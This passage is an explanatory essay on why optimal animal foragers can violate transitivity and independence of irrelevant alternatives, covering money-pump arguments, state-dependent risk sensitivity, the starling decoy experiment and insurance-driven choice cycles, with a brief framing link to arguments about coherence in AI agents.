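# When Incoherent Choice Is Adaptive, and What That Means for Optimized AI Agents

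## What consistent choice means and how it is tested

Choice is coherent when it fits one stable ranking of the options, or one fixed set of values attached to them. Economists treat coherence as the core of rational decision-making, in which an agent picks the option it values most. Huneman and Martens (2017) list starlings, hummingbirds, amoebas and honeybees among the species in which researchers have observed violations of the rules of rational choice. Biologists had reason to expect coherent choice in animals, because natural selection also maximizes something, favouring the traits that leave the most descendants. An animal shaped by selection should therefore apparently choose as if it had a single scale of value.

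For a long time, people usually put such behaviour down to error. Peter Trimmer, a mathematical biologist at the University of Bristol, recalled in BioEd Online's *Why irrational choices can be rational* that people had "simply assumed that it is not optimal". Trimmer and other theorists have since built models in which the best possible forager breaks the same rules. The question also interests artificial intelligence (AI) researchers, some of whom use theorems built on these rules to argue that capable AI agents will become coherent.

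### Rules for pairs and rules for menus

Transitivity requires that an agent that chooses A over B and B over C also choose A over C. A bird that takes seeds over berries and berries over worms should take seeds over worms. If it takes the worms, its choices form a cycle, and no ranking of the three foods can reproduce them. To test for transitivity, an experimenter offers each of the three pairs separately, many times, and checks whether the majority choices are transitive. They often are. For example, in *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017) tested male flies with females from a set of genetically uniform lines. The males' choices ranked the lines in a single order, and choosing that way gave the males more offspring.

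Preferences can form a cycle even when each comparison is sensible, because a different feature can decide each one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a choice among three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. The chooser prefers box 1 to box 2 because its red ball is nicer and the other colours seem equal. The chooser also prefers box 2 to box 3 for its green ball alone, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball.

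The other rules concern what happens when options are added. Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) requires that adding a less attractive third option does not change which of the first two the agent prefers. A bird that prefers feeder A to feeder B should still prefer A after someone adds feeder C, which is worse than both.

Animals rarely choose the same thing every time, so experimenters measure the proportion of choices each option receives and test those proportions against two further rules. The constant-ratio rule is a strict probabilistic form of IIA. It requires the ratio of A choices to B choices to stay the same when C is added. Regularity is more lenient and requires only that adding an option never raises the probability of choosing an existing one. Suppose a bird visits A on 60 percent of trials and B on 40 percent when only those two are available. The table shows whether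 four possible results with C present satisfy each rule.

| Share of choices with C present (A / B / C) | IIA | Constant-ratio rule | Regularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 / 32 / 20 | holds | holds | holds |
| 45 / 35 / 20 | holds | fails | holds |
| 39 / 40 / 21 | fails | fails | holds |
| 65 / 30 / 5 | holds | fails | fails |

The third and fourth rows show that choices can violate either IIA or regularity without violating the other. In the third, B overtakes A although neither has gained visits, which violates IIA but not regularity. In the fourth, A keeps its lead but gets more visits because a poor feeder appeared next to it.

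A standard experiment therefore mixes binary trials, which offer only the two focal options, with trinary trials, which add a third, inferior option often called a decoy. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* (2019) reports that roundworms preferred one odour to another by about two to one when the third option was a neutral buffer. When a third odour replaced the buffer, the preference reversed, again by about two to one, though only about 10 percent of the worms went to the third odour. The reversal violates IIA, and the result also violates regularity because the share going to the originally less preferred odour rose above its level in the two-option test.

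Those figures are shares of a population, and pooled choices can be inconsistent even when each individual's choices are consistent. If a third of a group ranks three options A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds of the group choose A over B, two thirds choose B over C, and two thirds choose C over A. This cycle is known as Condorcet's paradox. Pooling individuals with fixed rankings cannot produce a violation of regularity, however. An individual with a fixed ranking who passes over an odour when there are two will also pass over it when a third is added, so the odour's share of the group's choices cannot rise. The worm result is therefore harder to attribute to pooling than a cycle would be.

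Another difficulty arises only with animals. An experimenter can tell a human subject what the options are, but an animal has to learn them by sampling. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik, 2004) points out that this sampling can change the animal's state. For example, birds that train with a richer decoy eat more and may be less hungry when tested. The paper reports a decoy effect in starlings that disappeared once the experimenters equalized the birds' food intake.

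### Expected utility

The rules so far say nothing about chance. Expected utility theory extends them to gambles. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, states it for "prospects", which are probability distributions over final outcomes. Write p(o) for the probability that prospect X gives outcome o, and q(o) for the probability that prospect Y gives it. The theory says that there is a function u, assigning a number to each outcome, such that the agent finds X at least as good as Y exactly when

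Σ p(o) · u(o) ≥ Σ q(o) · u(o)

where each sum runs over all the outcomes. In plain words, one can attach a fixed number to every outcome, multiply each number by its probability and add up the results, and the agent will always favour the prospect with the larger total. Suppose a mango is worth 10, an apple 6 and nothing 0. The agent will take a certain apple over a coin toss for a mango, since 6 beats 5. It will give up the apple for a 70 percent chance of the mango, since 7 beats 6.

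The theorem does not require the agent to know these numbers or calculate anything. An expected utility maximizer is an agent whose choices fit the formula for some u. *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (2023) remarks, about economics in general, that utility maximization is a mathematical tool that economists do not take literally.

For prospects with finitely many possible outcomes, four axioms guarantee that such a function exists. Completeness requires the agent to prefer one of any two prospects or find them equally good. Transitivity is the familiar rule applied to gambles. Continuity requires, roughly, that a small enough chance of any outcome, however good or bad, can be outweighed. The fourth axiom is Independence, which readers often confuse with IIA.

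Independence is about adding the same possible outcome to two gambles. If an agent prefers an apple to a pear, it must also prefer a coin toss between an apple and nothing to a coin toss between a pear and nothing, because the chance of getting nothing is the same in both. IIA is about adding another option to the menu, which the agent could choose. An agent that judges every gamble only by its worst outcome satisfies IIA but violates Independence. Its ranking of options is stable, so adding an inferior option never changes its preferences. But although it prefers 5 units of food to 3, it is indifferent between a coin toss for 5 or nothing and a coin toss for 3 or nothing, because the worst outcome of both is nothing. The decoy experiments test IIA and its probabilistic relatives, so a failure in them is not direct evidence about Independence.

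### The money pump

The best-known objection to cyclic preferences, which goes back to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, is that a trader can exploit them to take an agent's money. For example, an agent might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and be willing to pay 1 unit of money for any swap it favours. It starts with A and 10 units. It pays the trader to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A. The agent favoured every swap, but it now has A again and only 7 units, and the trader can repeat the process.

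The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies two assumptions behind the money pump. First, the agent must be able to hold the items together with money, or with some other good that it can give up in small amounts. Second, however much the agent has already paid, it must still be willing to pay something more for the next swap, so an agent that grows reluctant to pay as its money runs out will eventually stop.

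A stronger objection is that the agent might look ahead. Suppose it knows that the three offers are coming and reasons backward from the last. If it held B, it would pay 1 unit for A. Accepting B at the second offer would therefore leave it with A and 7 units, and it would rather keep C and 9 units. So it buys C at the first offer and refuses the rest, having paid once for something it preferred to what it had.

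Gustafsson accepts that foresight defeats the simple pump and replies by rearranging the offers. The agent again holds A and 10 units. The trader first offers to let it pay 1 unit to keep A and end the offers. If it refuses, it can take B for free, which also ends the offers. If it refuses again, it can take C for free or keep A. The agent reasons backward. At the last step it would take C over A, so at the middle step it would be choosing between B and C, and would take B. The first choice is therefore between A with 9 units and B with 10, and the agent pays if having A rather than B is worth more than 1 unit to it. If it had refused all three offers, it would have kept A and all 10 units. Each step is reasonable given the agent's preferences, so Gustafsson concludes that the preferences are at fault.

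In game theory terms, the agent has followed a dominated strategy, meaning that some available alternative never does worse and sometimes does better by the agent's own preferences. The argument has force because it doesn't rely on an outside standard of what the agent should want.

### Two meanings of "rational"

Biologists do have an outside standard. Alex Kacelnik, one of the authors of the starling study, distinguished several senses of rationality, and Bhui, Dorst and colleagues, in *The roots of rationality*, restate them. Economic rationality, or E-rationality, is consistency: choices that one stable preference ordering could have produced, whatever process lies behind them. Biological rationality, or B-rationality, is behaviour that maximizes fitness, roughly an animal's expected contribution of descendants to later generations. (A further sense, which psychologists and philosophers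 favour, concerns the quality of the reasoning behind a decision, and most animal experiments leave it aside.)

Neither property guarantees the other. An animal that always ranked foods in exact reverse order of nourishment would pass every test of consistency and still starve. In *Peacemaking among Inconsistent Rationalities?*, Gigerenzer highlights an example from Kacelnik and colleagues in which animals occasionally try a poorer source of food to find out whether it has improved. This habit is good for them even though it can make their choices look intransitive.

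In *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, Houston, McNamara and Steer concentrate on two explanations for apparently bad decisions. The first is that the bad decision is a side effect of how rules evolve. Selection acts on a rule's overall reproductive success, and several rules may do equally well in the environment where they evolved but differ widely in a laboratory, where some may do very badly. The animal then really does lose food in the experiment, though its rule worked well where it evolved. The second explanation is that the observer has misjudged what the best behaviour would be, in which case the animal may not have lost anything.

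### Single choices and whole policies

Much of the apparent conflict between consistency and fitness comes from a mismatch between what the axioms are about and what experimenters record. Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments*, observe that the axioms refer to one-off choices, while an experiment samples a long sequence of choices from an animal's life. A one-off choice can be very large, however. It can be a single choice among policies, where a policy is a complete rule that says what to do in every situation the agent may meet. (Biologists say "decision rule".)

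A made-up example shows the difference. A forager will make 100 visits, each to one of two patches. Patch A always yields 5 units of food. Patch B yields 3, but there is a one-in-five chance that just after the fiftieth visit it will improve to 10 and stay there. Always visiting A yields 500 units. Another policy is to visit A but check B on every tenth visit, and to stay with B if it has improved. If B never improves, each of the ten checks yields 2 units less than a visit to A, and the forager ends with 480. If B does improve, the forager discovers this on visit 60 and ends with 695. The probability-weighted average is 523, which is more than the 500 from always visiting A, so choosing to check is coherent when treated as a single choice between two policies.

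Suppose an observer records each visit. For nine visits, the forager chooses the patch that yields 5 units over the one that yields 3. On the tenth, it chooses the 3-unit patch, then goes back to the 5-unit patch. No fixed ranking of the patches by yield produces this record, yet it comes from the better of the two policies.

This also resolves an apparent disagreement. Fawcett and colleagues describe the axioms as necessary and sufficient for maximizing expected benefit, whereas Gigerenzer endorses the claim that they are neither necessary nor sufficient for adaptive behaviour. Once fitness is set as the thing to maximize, the axioms govern the choice among policies, but not each act that the chosen policy calls for. The axioms alone do not require that fitness be the thing maximized.

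### Two questions for any inconsistency

Some inconsistent choices become consistent under redescription, which means restating the options to include the chooser's state, future availability or information. Schuck-Paim and colleagues describe a diner who prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee just after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. The diner's state changes between choices, so "lamb when hungry" and "lamb when full" are different options and the preferences don't form a cycle. The forager's tenth visit can be redescribed in the same way, as a choice of "3 units plus fresh news about B".

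Changes of menu can work this way too. A polite guest declines the last apple in the bowl because taking the last piece of fruit is rude, but takes an apple if there is also an orange. In another case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a visitor who likes to stay for tea leaves in a hurry when the host offers a choice of tea or cocaine. The visitor doesn't want the cocaine, but learns something about the host from the offer.

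Redescription needs limits, though. The victim of a money pump could claim that "A after three swaps" is a different outcome from plain A. Gustafsson objects that if one may divide outcomes as finely as one likes, every sequence of choices counts as rational. He proposes treating two outcomes as distinct only where it is rational to care about the difference. Animal researchers have a more practical check. If hunger is supposed to explain a reversal, they can hold hunger constant and see whether the reversal goes away, as the starling experimenters did. A redescription is justified if it picks out something measurable and predicts when the inconsistency will stop.

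Whether anyone could exploit the inconsistency is a separate question. A cook who sells the diner lamb, then ice cream, then coffee is not running a money pump, because the diner gets a meal for the money. A money pump has to return the agent to where it began in every respect it cares about, except that it is poorer. Choices that depend on which other options are available are easier to exploit. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y when only those two are available, but prefers Y to X when Z is also available, with no good reason for the switch. A trader who controls Z can charge the agent to swap Y for X, add Z, charge it to swap back, then remove Z and start again. Marketers and political campaigners do something milder when they arrange options to steer people's preferences.

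But the trader in this story has to control the menu, know how the agent will respond and meet it repeatedly. An agent can also lose to someone who knows more than it does, and Gustafsson does not count that as a sign of irrationality. A worm whose preference flips when a third odour is present is exploitable in theory. Whether it loses anything in the soil depends on how often those three odours occur together there, and on whether some other creature benefits from arranging them.

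## How energy reserves change an animal's preferences

A meal can save a starving animal's life but make almost no difference to one that has just eaten. An animal that maximizes its chance of survival should therefore choose differently as its reserves rise and fall, even when its options stay the same. Biologists call this state-dependent behaviour.

### A bird at dusk

Suppose a small bird has one foraging choice left before a winter night, when it cannot feed. It needs 20 units of energy to live until morning. A safe option gives 5 units, and a risky option gives 0 or 10 with equal odds, so both average 5.

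A bird with 16 units of energy in reserve needs 4 more to survive. It is certain to get them from the safe option but has only a 0.5 chance of getting them from the risky one. A bird with 12 units needs 8 more. The safe option never provides that many and the risky one still does half the time, so the risky option is now the better choice, even though neither option has changed.

The goal has not changed either. Both choices fit the expected utility formula with u = 1 for ending the day with at least 20 units and u = 0 otherwise. But the same 5 units of food take the better-fed bird to 21 units and the hungrier one only to 17, so only the better-fed bird gets enough to survive. A bird that already has 20 units will survive and a bird with 5 will die whatever it picks, so neither has any reason to prefer one option over another.

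### The energy-budget rule

In 1980 Thomas Caraco and colleagues offered yellow-eyed juncos, a kind of small songbird, a choice of two feeders. *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* (2021) recounts that one feeder always gave the same medium number of seeds, while the other gave a varying number with the same average. The experimenters inferred from the birds' choices how much they valued each number of seeds. When the birds had plenty of energy, the value curve was concave: each extra seed added less value than the one before. An animal with such a curve loses more value from a bad draw than it gains from an equally large good one, so it avoids risk. When the birds were short of energy, each extra seed added more value than the one before, and they favoured the varying feeder.

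David Stephens formalized the idea in 1981 as the energy-budget rule, which Houston and Rosenström (2023), in *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging*, set out. Write x for the animal's present reserves, g for the average rate at which it gains energy, s for the time left to forage and R for the reserves it needs at dusk. If two options have the same average gain but one is more variable, the animal should choose

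- the more variable option when x + g · s < R
- the less variable option when x + g · s > R

An animal should gamble if an average day would leave it short of energy, and play safe otherwise.

The rule follows from the shape of the normal distribution. If the bird uses one option all day, its reserves at dusk are roughly normally distributed around an average μ = x + g · s, with a standard deviation σ. Its chance of survival is

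1 − Φ((R − μ) / σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. When μ is above R, more spread pushes some outcomes below the requirement. When μ is below R, only spread can lift any outcome above it. The table gives the chances for a bird that needs 100 units, if the variable option has a standard deviation of 33 and the safe option has none.

| Average reserves at dusk | Survival with safe option | Survival with variable option |
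|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 90 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 110 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 150 | 1 | 0.94 |
| 230 | 1 | over 0.999 |

The choice matters a great deal near the requirement and hardly at all far from it. In Stephens's model, the bird commits to one option for the day, but Houston and Rosenström note that the rule also holds for a bird that can switch during the day.

### How well the rule has held up

Experiments have given the rule weak support. Houston and Rosenström cite a 2013 review of 35 studies that manipulated animals' energy budgets. Only 10 of them found the predicted switch between avoiding and seeking variable amounts of food. *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task* (2025) found that rats spent less time in risky patches than in standard ones when travel between patches was quick. When travel was slow, which made food harder to get,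 they spent equal time in both. Their aversion to risk faded, as one might expect, but they did not start to prefer risk.

Lim, Wittek and Parkinson (2015), in *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity*, defend a gradual version of the rule. They argue that natural selection acts against a wrong choice only if it reduces fitness, and in the last row of the table it barely does. An experiment on well-fed animals might therefore find indifference, or even a preference for risk, without contradicting the theory. They add that the model describes a small bird on a winter night, and that the negative results tend to come from larger species, which can survive a bad day more easily. They also point out that the main rival theory, in which aversion to variable amounts is a side effect of how animals perceive quantity, did no better. It predicts consistent risk aversion, which only 8 of the 35 studies found.

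This defence makes the rule harder to test. If any result is acceptable when an animal is far from starvation, only experiments that keep small animals close to their energy requirement can test the rule. Other needs, such as breeding, also complicate the prediction. Suppose the bird in the table survives with 100 units but can also breed if it reaches 300. With average reserves of 290, the safe option guarantees survival but rules out breeding. A variable option with a standard deviation of 100 gives about a 97 percent chance of survival and a 46 percent chance of breeding. If survival and breeding matter equally, this well-fed bird should choose the variable option. A very hungry bird, though, should sometimes choose the safe option, because a run of bad luck could kill it before dusk.

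The rule also has trouble with sequences of choices. A bird that gambles and loses is further below its requirement than before, so it has at least as much reason to gamble again. Houston and Rosenström show that, under the rule, an animal should never leave the variable option after a loss, yet monkeys and people often do. They also cite evidence that hunger or thirst changes attitudes to risk in mice and humans. The evidence therefore supports the broad claim that state affects choice better than it supports this particular rule about when to gamble.

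### How hunger can produce a decoy effect

An animal's energy reserves can also make its choices depend on which options are available, because those options affect how much it eats. *The Starling as a Rational Decision-Maker* (Schuck-Paim, 2003) gives an example in which a forager trying to survive violates regularity. The forager has five choices left and starts 2 units short of the reserves it needs. Each visit to patch A adds 1 unit, and visits to patch B add nothing. The forager visits B as often as it safely can, to check whether B has improved. With only these two patches, it must visit A twice and can visit B three times, so A gets 40 percent of its visits.

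Suppose a patch C is added, where the forager loses 1 unit because finding and handling the food uses more energy than the food supplies. The forager tries C once to sample it. It is then 3 units short with four choices left, so it must visit A three times and can visit B only once. Adding a worse patch has raised A's share of choices from 40 to 60 percent. Schuck-Paim offers this as a possibility and does not argue that such sequences are common.

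Published decoy experiments may contain similar effects. In a 2002 study, rufous hummingbirds favoured the richer of two artificial flowers more strongly when a poorer third type was present. Schuck-Paim and colleagues point out that the two main flowers supplied 92.0 and 81.9 joules per second and the decoy only 59.5. Birds visited the decoy on about a fifth of their choices. If they had split their other visits equally, they would have gained about 7 percent more energy without the decoy than with it. The stronger preference for the richer flower might have been a response to hunger.

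A 2001 experiment with grey jays has the same weakness. Jays chose between one raisin a short way into a tube and three raisins deeper inside, where a bird may be in more danger from predators. Jays that had gathered about 25 raisins in earlier trials were more willing to go deep than those that had gathered about 62. The experimenter attributed the difference to the options each group had seen before, but the jays with fewer raisins also had more to gain from three more. These experiments don't test either reinterpretation, because they didn't hold the birds' intake constant.

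### The starling experiment

Schuck-Paim and colleagues then ran that test on European starlings. They wanted to know whether a decoy changes how a bird compares the other options or only changes how hungry the bird is. Psychologists had proposed the first explanation for people. Each option was a coloured key that delivered a fixed amount of food after a fixed delay, followed by a 60-second wait before the next trial. The last column of the table includes that wait.

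| Option | Units of food | Delay (seconds) | Units per second of delay | Units per minute overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large focal option | 5 | 10 | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| Quick focal option | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Large decoy | 5 | 20 | 0.25 | 3.8 |
| Quick decoy | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.9 |

The experimenters gave the focal options the same ratio of amount to delay because earlier work had found that this ratio strongly predicts animals' choices. Both decoys had half that ratio, but a bird that met the large decoy would eat much more than one that met the quick decoy. It would also eat more overall than a bird that met the quick focal option. The starlings still treated both decoys as inferior, and Schuck-Paim reports that they preferred either focal option to a decoy when offered both.

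The 28 starlings were wild-caught and lived in individual cages. On some trials only one key flashed, so that the bird could learn what that key gave. On others two or three keys flashed, and the bird's first peck counted as its choice. Six of the birds took part in a preliminary test, which confirmed that starlings could tell the amounts apart.

Ten other birds chose between the two focal options without a decoy. In every block of three trials, they also received free food that matched one of the decoys in amount and delay. Each bird had 20 sessions with the richer supplement and 20 with the leaner one, and the experimenters analysed the last five sessions of each. The birds chose the large option more often when they received the leaner supplement (F = 12.1, p < 0.008). One bird's choices had not settled, and excluding it strengthened the result (F = 18.9, p = 0.003).

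The remaining twelve birds encountered the decoys, one in each treatment. Each block of nine trials contained three trials with a single key, two choices among all three options, two between the focal options, and two between a focal option and the decoy. The experimenters let intake vary for six of these birds. They tended to choose the large option more often in the treatment with the quick decoy, when they were eating less (F = 7.4, p = 0.06). For the other six, the experimenters added food and waiting time in every block to bring intake up to the same level in both treatments. These birds showed no significant difference between treatments (F = 0.2, p = 0.677).

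Those figures come from trials that offered only the two focal options. The experimenters also compared two-option trials from the leaner treatment with three-option trials from the richer one. Among birds with uncontrolled intake, the quick option's share rose when the decoy was present, which violates regularity (F = 7.8, p = 0.049). The large option's share relative to the quick one fell, which violates the constant-ratio rule (F = 9.2, p = 0.039). But they found no significant violation when they compared two-option and three-option trials within a single treatment, where the bird's hunger was the same in both. They also found none in the birds with equalized intake.

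According to Schuck-Paim and colleagues, the preference shifted in this direction because a fuller bird lost less by passing up the large option, even though that option always gave more food in the long run. To illustrate, suppose fitness is the square root of reserves and both options have the same delay. A bird with 4 units that chooses 2 more units over 5 loses √9 − √6, or about 0.55, in fitness. A bird with 16 units loses √21 − √18, or about 0.34, by the same choice. If birds make a mistake less often when they lose more by it, the hungrier bird will choose the large option more consistently. Birds with uncontrolled intake were also slower to start pecking in the richer treatment, which fits a difference in motivation.

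### How strong the result is

Each group had six birds, so only a large effect could reach significance, and the null result in the controlled group does not rule out a moderate decoy effect. The main result in the uncontrolled group was marginal. Schuck-Paim analysed the last six sessions of each treatment, instead of the five used in the later paper, and obtained a slightly weaker result (F = 5.1, p = 0.07).

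A bigger problem is that a p of 0.06 in one group and 0.677 in the other does not show that the groups differed. Showing that would require testing whether the decoys shifted preference more in one group than in the other. Schuck-Paim and colleagues tested each group separately, partly because starlings differ widely in how much energy they need, which makes comparisons between birds noisy. The extra feeding also equalized intake by raising every bird in the controlled group to the highest level, so some of those birds may have been too full to care much which option they got.

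Other results support the hunger explanation more strongly than those two p-values do. The experiment without decoys manipulated feeding directly and produced a clear effect. In the uncontrolled group, the preference for the large option also grew faster over a session with the quick decoy than with the large decoy (F = 27.35, p = 0.006), as expected if the gap in food eaten was widening. The shift appeared in choices between the two focal options, when no decoy was on offer. The birds chose the large focal option less when the large decoy was in use, which is the opposite of what the leading psychological account predicts. On that account, the large decoy should make the large focal option look better, because the focal option gives the same amount of food sooner than the decoy does.

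An earlier experiment in the thesis, omitted from the published paper, provides evidence both for and against intake as the explanation. Twelve starlings took part, six with each decoy. The two groups differed clearly in their choices between the focal options (F = 11.6, p < 0.01), and the birds with the large decoy had about 13 percent higher intake. But the birds with the quick decoy favoured the large option less when that decoy was present than when it was absent. Overall intake cannot explain this shift, because it occurred within a single treatment. The shift did not recur in the later experiment, so it may have been chance or a real but weak effect of comparison.

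Differences in hunger can create a decoy effect in starlings, and experimenters who do not control food intake cannot tell whether such an effect comes from hunger or from a change in how the bird compares options. Schuck-Paim and colleagues do not claim that hunger explains every reported violation. They also warn that the direction of hunger's effect is hard to predict, since some other studies have found that hungrier animals favour the quicker reward. Starlings can also come to prefer a food because they were hungry when they first encountered it, so past hunger matters as well as present hunger. Even when intake is equal, an animal might have good reason to take account of an option it doesn't choose, for instance because that option serves as insurance.

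### Consistency within each state

When hunger does cause the violation, redescribing each choice to include the animal's energy needs removes it, as a similar redescription did for the diner choosing between lamb, ice cream and coffee. The bird at dusk prefers the safe option when it needs 4 units and the risky one when it needs 8. These preferences only seem to conflict when an observer pools choices made in the two states.

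Suppose an experimenter offers the bird two options on 100 evenings, then adds a poor decoy for 100 more. The bird eats less during the days with the decoy, so it more often reaches dusk needing 8 units. It also takes the decoy by mistake one time in ten.

| Evenings | Safe | Risky | Decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options, needs 4 units | 80 | 0 | – |
| Two options, needs 8 units | 0 | 20 | – |
| **Two options, pooled** | **80** | **20** | – |
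| Three options, needs 4 units | 27 | 0 | 3 |
| Three options, needs 8 units | 0 | 63 | 7 |
| **Three options, pooled** | **27** | **63** | **10** |

In the pooled rows, the decoy raises the risky option's share from 20 to 63 percent and reverses the preference, which violates both regularity and IIA. Within each state, the favoured option's share falls from 100 to 90 percent and no other focal option gains, so both rules hold.

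A trader could not run a money pump on a bird that accepts a swap only when it improves the bird's chance of survival, because that chance would be higher after every swap. The bird would also take into account any energy it must give up for the swap. For example, a bird that needs 4.5 units and holds the gamble would prefer the safe option, which gives 5 units, but it would not give up 1 unit of its reserves to switch, because it would then need 5.5 units.

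Real animals may follow simpler rules, and a rule that responds only to present hunger could be exploitable. An animal using such a rule might trade away stored food for little in the afternoon, then give up much more to get it back at dusk. An animal that took the coming night into account would require more in exchange for the food in the afternoon.

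## Why the best choice depends on options not taken

The starling experimenters removed a decoy effect by equalizing how much the birds ate. Some decoy effects should remain after that treatment, even in a forager that never makes a mistake. An option that the animal doesn't eat, and that doesn't change its hunger, can still change the value of the others by protecting the animal against bad luck later or by making its time more valuable.

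### A dangerous meal held in reserve

Places with more food often hold more predators. An animal that maximizes its long-term survival should avoid danger when well fed and go wherever food is most likely when close to starving. Fawcett and colleagues point out that between these extremes, the best choice depends on how likely the animal is to run short later, which in turn depends on what food it will be able to reach then. If today's options will still be there tomorrow, the animal can leave a dangerous but dependable food source alone today and keep it as insurance for an emergency. Without that source, the animal may have to take bigger risks now to keep its reserves at a safe level.

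*Fatness and fitness* (2016) models how large that margin should be. In one version, an animal either rests, which is perfectly safe but brings no food, or forages, which brings food and a small risk of predation. It does best to forage whenever its reserves fall below a threshold. Setting the threshold too low reduces survival much more than setting it too high, because the risk of starvation rises very quickly as reserves shrink, whereas the risk of predation rises only slowly as they grow. A dependable emergency food makes low reserves less deadly, so an animal that has one needs a smaller margin.

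According to Fawcett and colleagues, this kind of insurance can make optimal behaviour violate regularity. Suppose a predator can hunt any of three herds.

| Herd | Chance of being killed | Chance of getting food |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.002 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.004 | 1.0 |

Suppose, for simplicity, that the predator hunts once a day, starves unless it makes a kill within two days, and can rest safely once it has eaten. If only A and B are nearby, its best option after a failed first hunt is B, which leaves it with a 40 percent chance of dying. The total risk of death is therefore about 24 percent if it hunts A first and about 16 percent if it hunts B first, so it should hunt B first.

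If C is also nearby, a failed first hunt adds very little risk, because the predator can hunt C the next day and face only a 0.4 percent risk. Its total risk is now 0.34 percent if it starts with A, 0.36 percent if it starts with B and 0.40 percent if it starts with C, so it should hunt A. Adding C changes the best choice from B to A, even though the predator does not hunt C that day and never will if the first hunt succeeds.

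The switch depends on how much a failed hunt lowers the predator's chance of survival. Hunting B instead of A adds 0.001 to the chance of being killed and 0.2 to the chance of eating, so it is worthwhile only if a failed hunt lowers the chance of survival by more than 0.001 / 0.2, or 0.005. Moving from B to C adds 0.002 to the chance of being killed and 0.4 to the chance of eating, which gives the same threshold. B is therefore almost never the best choice when all three herds are present. The predator should hunt A, the safest herd, if failure lowers its chance of survival by less than 0.005, and C, the most dependable one, if failure lowers it by more.

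The same thing happens over a longer life. Suppose the predator still hunts every day, but each kill fills it up, and it starves only after ten failures in a row. With A and B alone, its best policy is to hunt A while it has at least eight days of reserves left and B when it has seven or fewer. With C present, it should hunt A until it has one day of reserves left, then hunt C. It will hunt C on only about one day in 250, yet adding C raises its chance of surviving 1,000 days from about 27 percent to 36 percent.

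Adding C also raises the share of days on which the predator hunts A from about 85 percent to more than 99 percent, which violates regularity. In the dusk example, a similar violation disappeared once the choices were split by how much energy the bird needed. Here, an experimenter who compared only animals in the same state, as Schuck-Paim and colleagues recommend, would still find the violation, because a predator with five days of reserves always hunts B when C is absent and always hunts A when C is present.

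### How a backup can produce a cycle

Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007) showed in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* that insurance can also make the best choices intransitive. The two-day timetable can reproduce the effect with different figures for the three herds. Hunting herd A now gives the predator a 1 percent chance of being killed and a 40 percent chance of food. The chances are 8 and 70 percent for B, and 10 and 100 percent for C. The predator meets two herds at a time and expects both to stay until the next day.

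| Herds nearby | Survival if it hunts the first herd today | Survival if it hunts the second herd today | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 78% | 82% | B |
| B and C | 89% | 90% | C |
| A and C | 93% | 90% | A |

The predator chooses B over A, C over B, and A over C. It is in the same condition each time, with two days left to make a kill. Each choice has a simple reason:

- Without C, failing on the first day is so dangerous that the extra food from B is worth the extra risk.
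- C is only slightly more dangerous than B and always provides a meal, so there is little point in trying B first.
- A is so much safer than C that it is worth trying first, with C in reserve.

The cycle depends on the set of available options lasting. Suppose instead that all three herds will be nearby tomorrow, whichever two are nearby today. The predator can then always fall back on C, and its chance of survival is 93, 89 or 90 percent if it starts with A, B or C respectively. It should choose A over C, C over B and A over B, so its choices no longer form a cycle. In general, if today's options don't help predict tomorrow's, a failed hunt does the same harm whichever pair is present, and the predator can score each herd on a single scale. Waksberg and colleagues argued that irregular choice could succeed without this link between present and future, but Fawcett and colleagues reply that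 the Waksberg model left out the optimal rule.

In the example, the predator should still choose A over C even if C might leave, as long as C has at least a 90 percent chance of being there the next day. If the chance is lower, the predator should hunt C at once. The threshold is higher in the regularity example, where a predator with two days left should rely on C only if it is more than 99.7 percent likely to stay, because the danger of hunting C is tiny compared with that of facing the last day without it. Whether insurance changes an animal's choices in the wild therefore depends on how long its food sources last, as well as on which ones are present.

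### The cost of time

Insurance matters to an animal that could be harmed by a run of bad luck. A forager that just gathers as much food as it can over a long period doesn't need insurance, but it still has to decide how to spend its time.

The classic prey model from foraging theory, which *Neuroethology of reward and decision making* sets out, defines the rate of gain as energy divided by the time spent searching for food and handling it (catching, opening and eating it). Suppose a large item gives 10 units of energy, a small one gives 3, and each takes 2 units of time to handle. If finding each large item takes another 2 units of time, a forager that eats only large items gains 10 / 4 = 2.5 units of energy per unit of time. A small item yields only 3 / 2 = 1.5 during handling, so the forager should skip small items. If large items take 18 units of time to find, eating only those yields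 10 / 20 = 0.5, and the forager should eat every small item it meets.

The small item is identical in both cases, but the opportunity cost of time has changed. This is what the forager could have gained on average in the time the item takes up, and the large items determine it even when none is in sight.

The idea becomes exact with a little algebra. Let g be the highest long-run rate of gain that any policy can achieve in a given environment. Suppose some policy brings in E units of energy per decision on average and uses T units of time. Its rate E / T cannot be more than g, so E − g · T is zero for the best policy and no higher than zero for any other. The best policy is therefore the one that maximizes E − g · T. If the forager's choice has no effect on what turns up next, it can achieve this by choosing at each decision the item with the largest value of

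e − g · h

where e is the item's energy and h its handling time. The second term, g · h, is the opportunity cost.

The higher g is, the more valuable the forager's time, and the more it should favour items it can finish quickly over items that give more energy but take longer. Two equally hungry, equally skilled foragers offered the same pair of items can therefore have good reason to choose differently.

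### A cycle with no change in hunger

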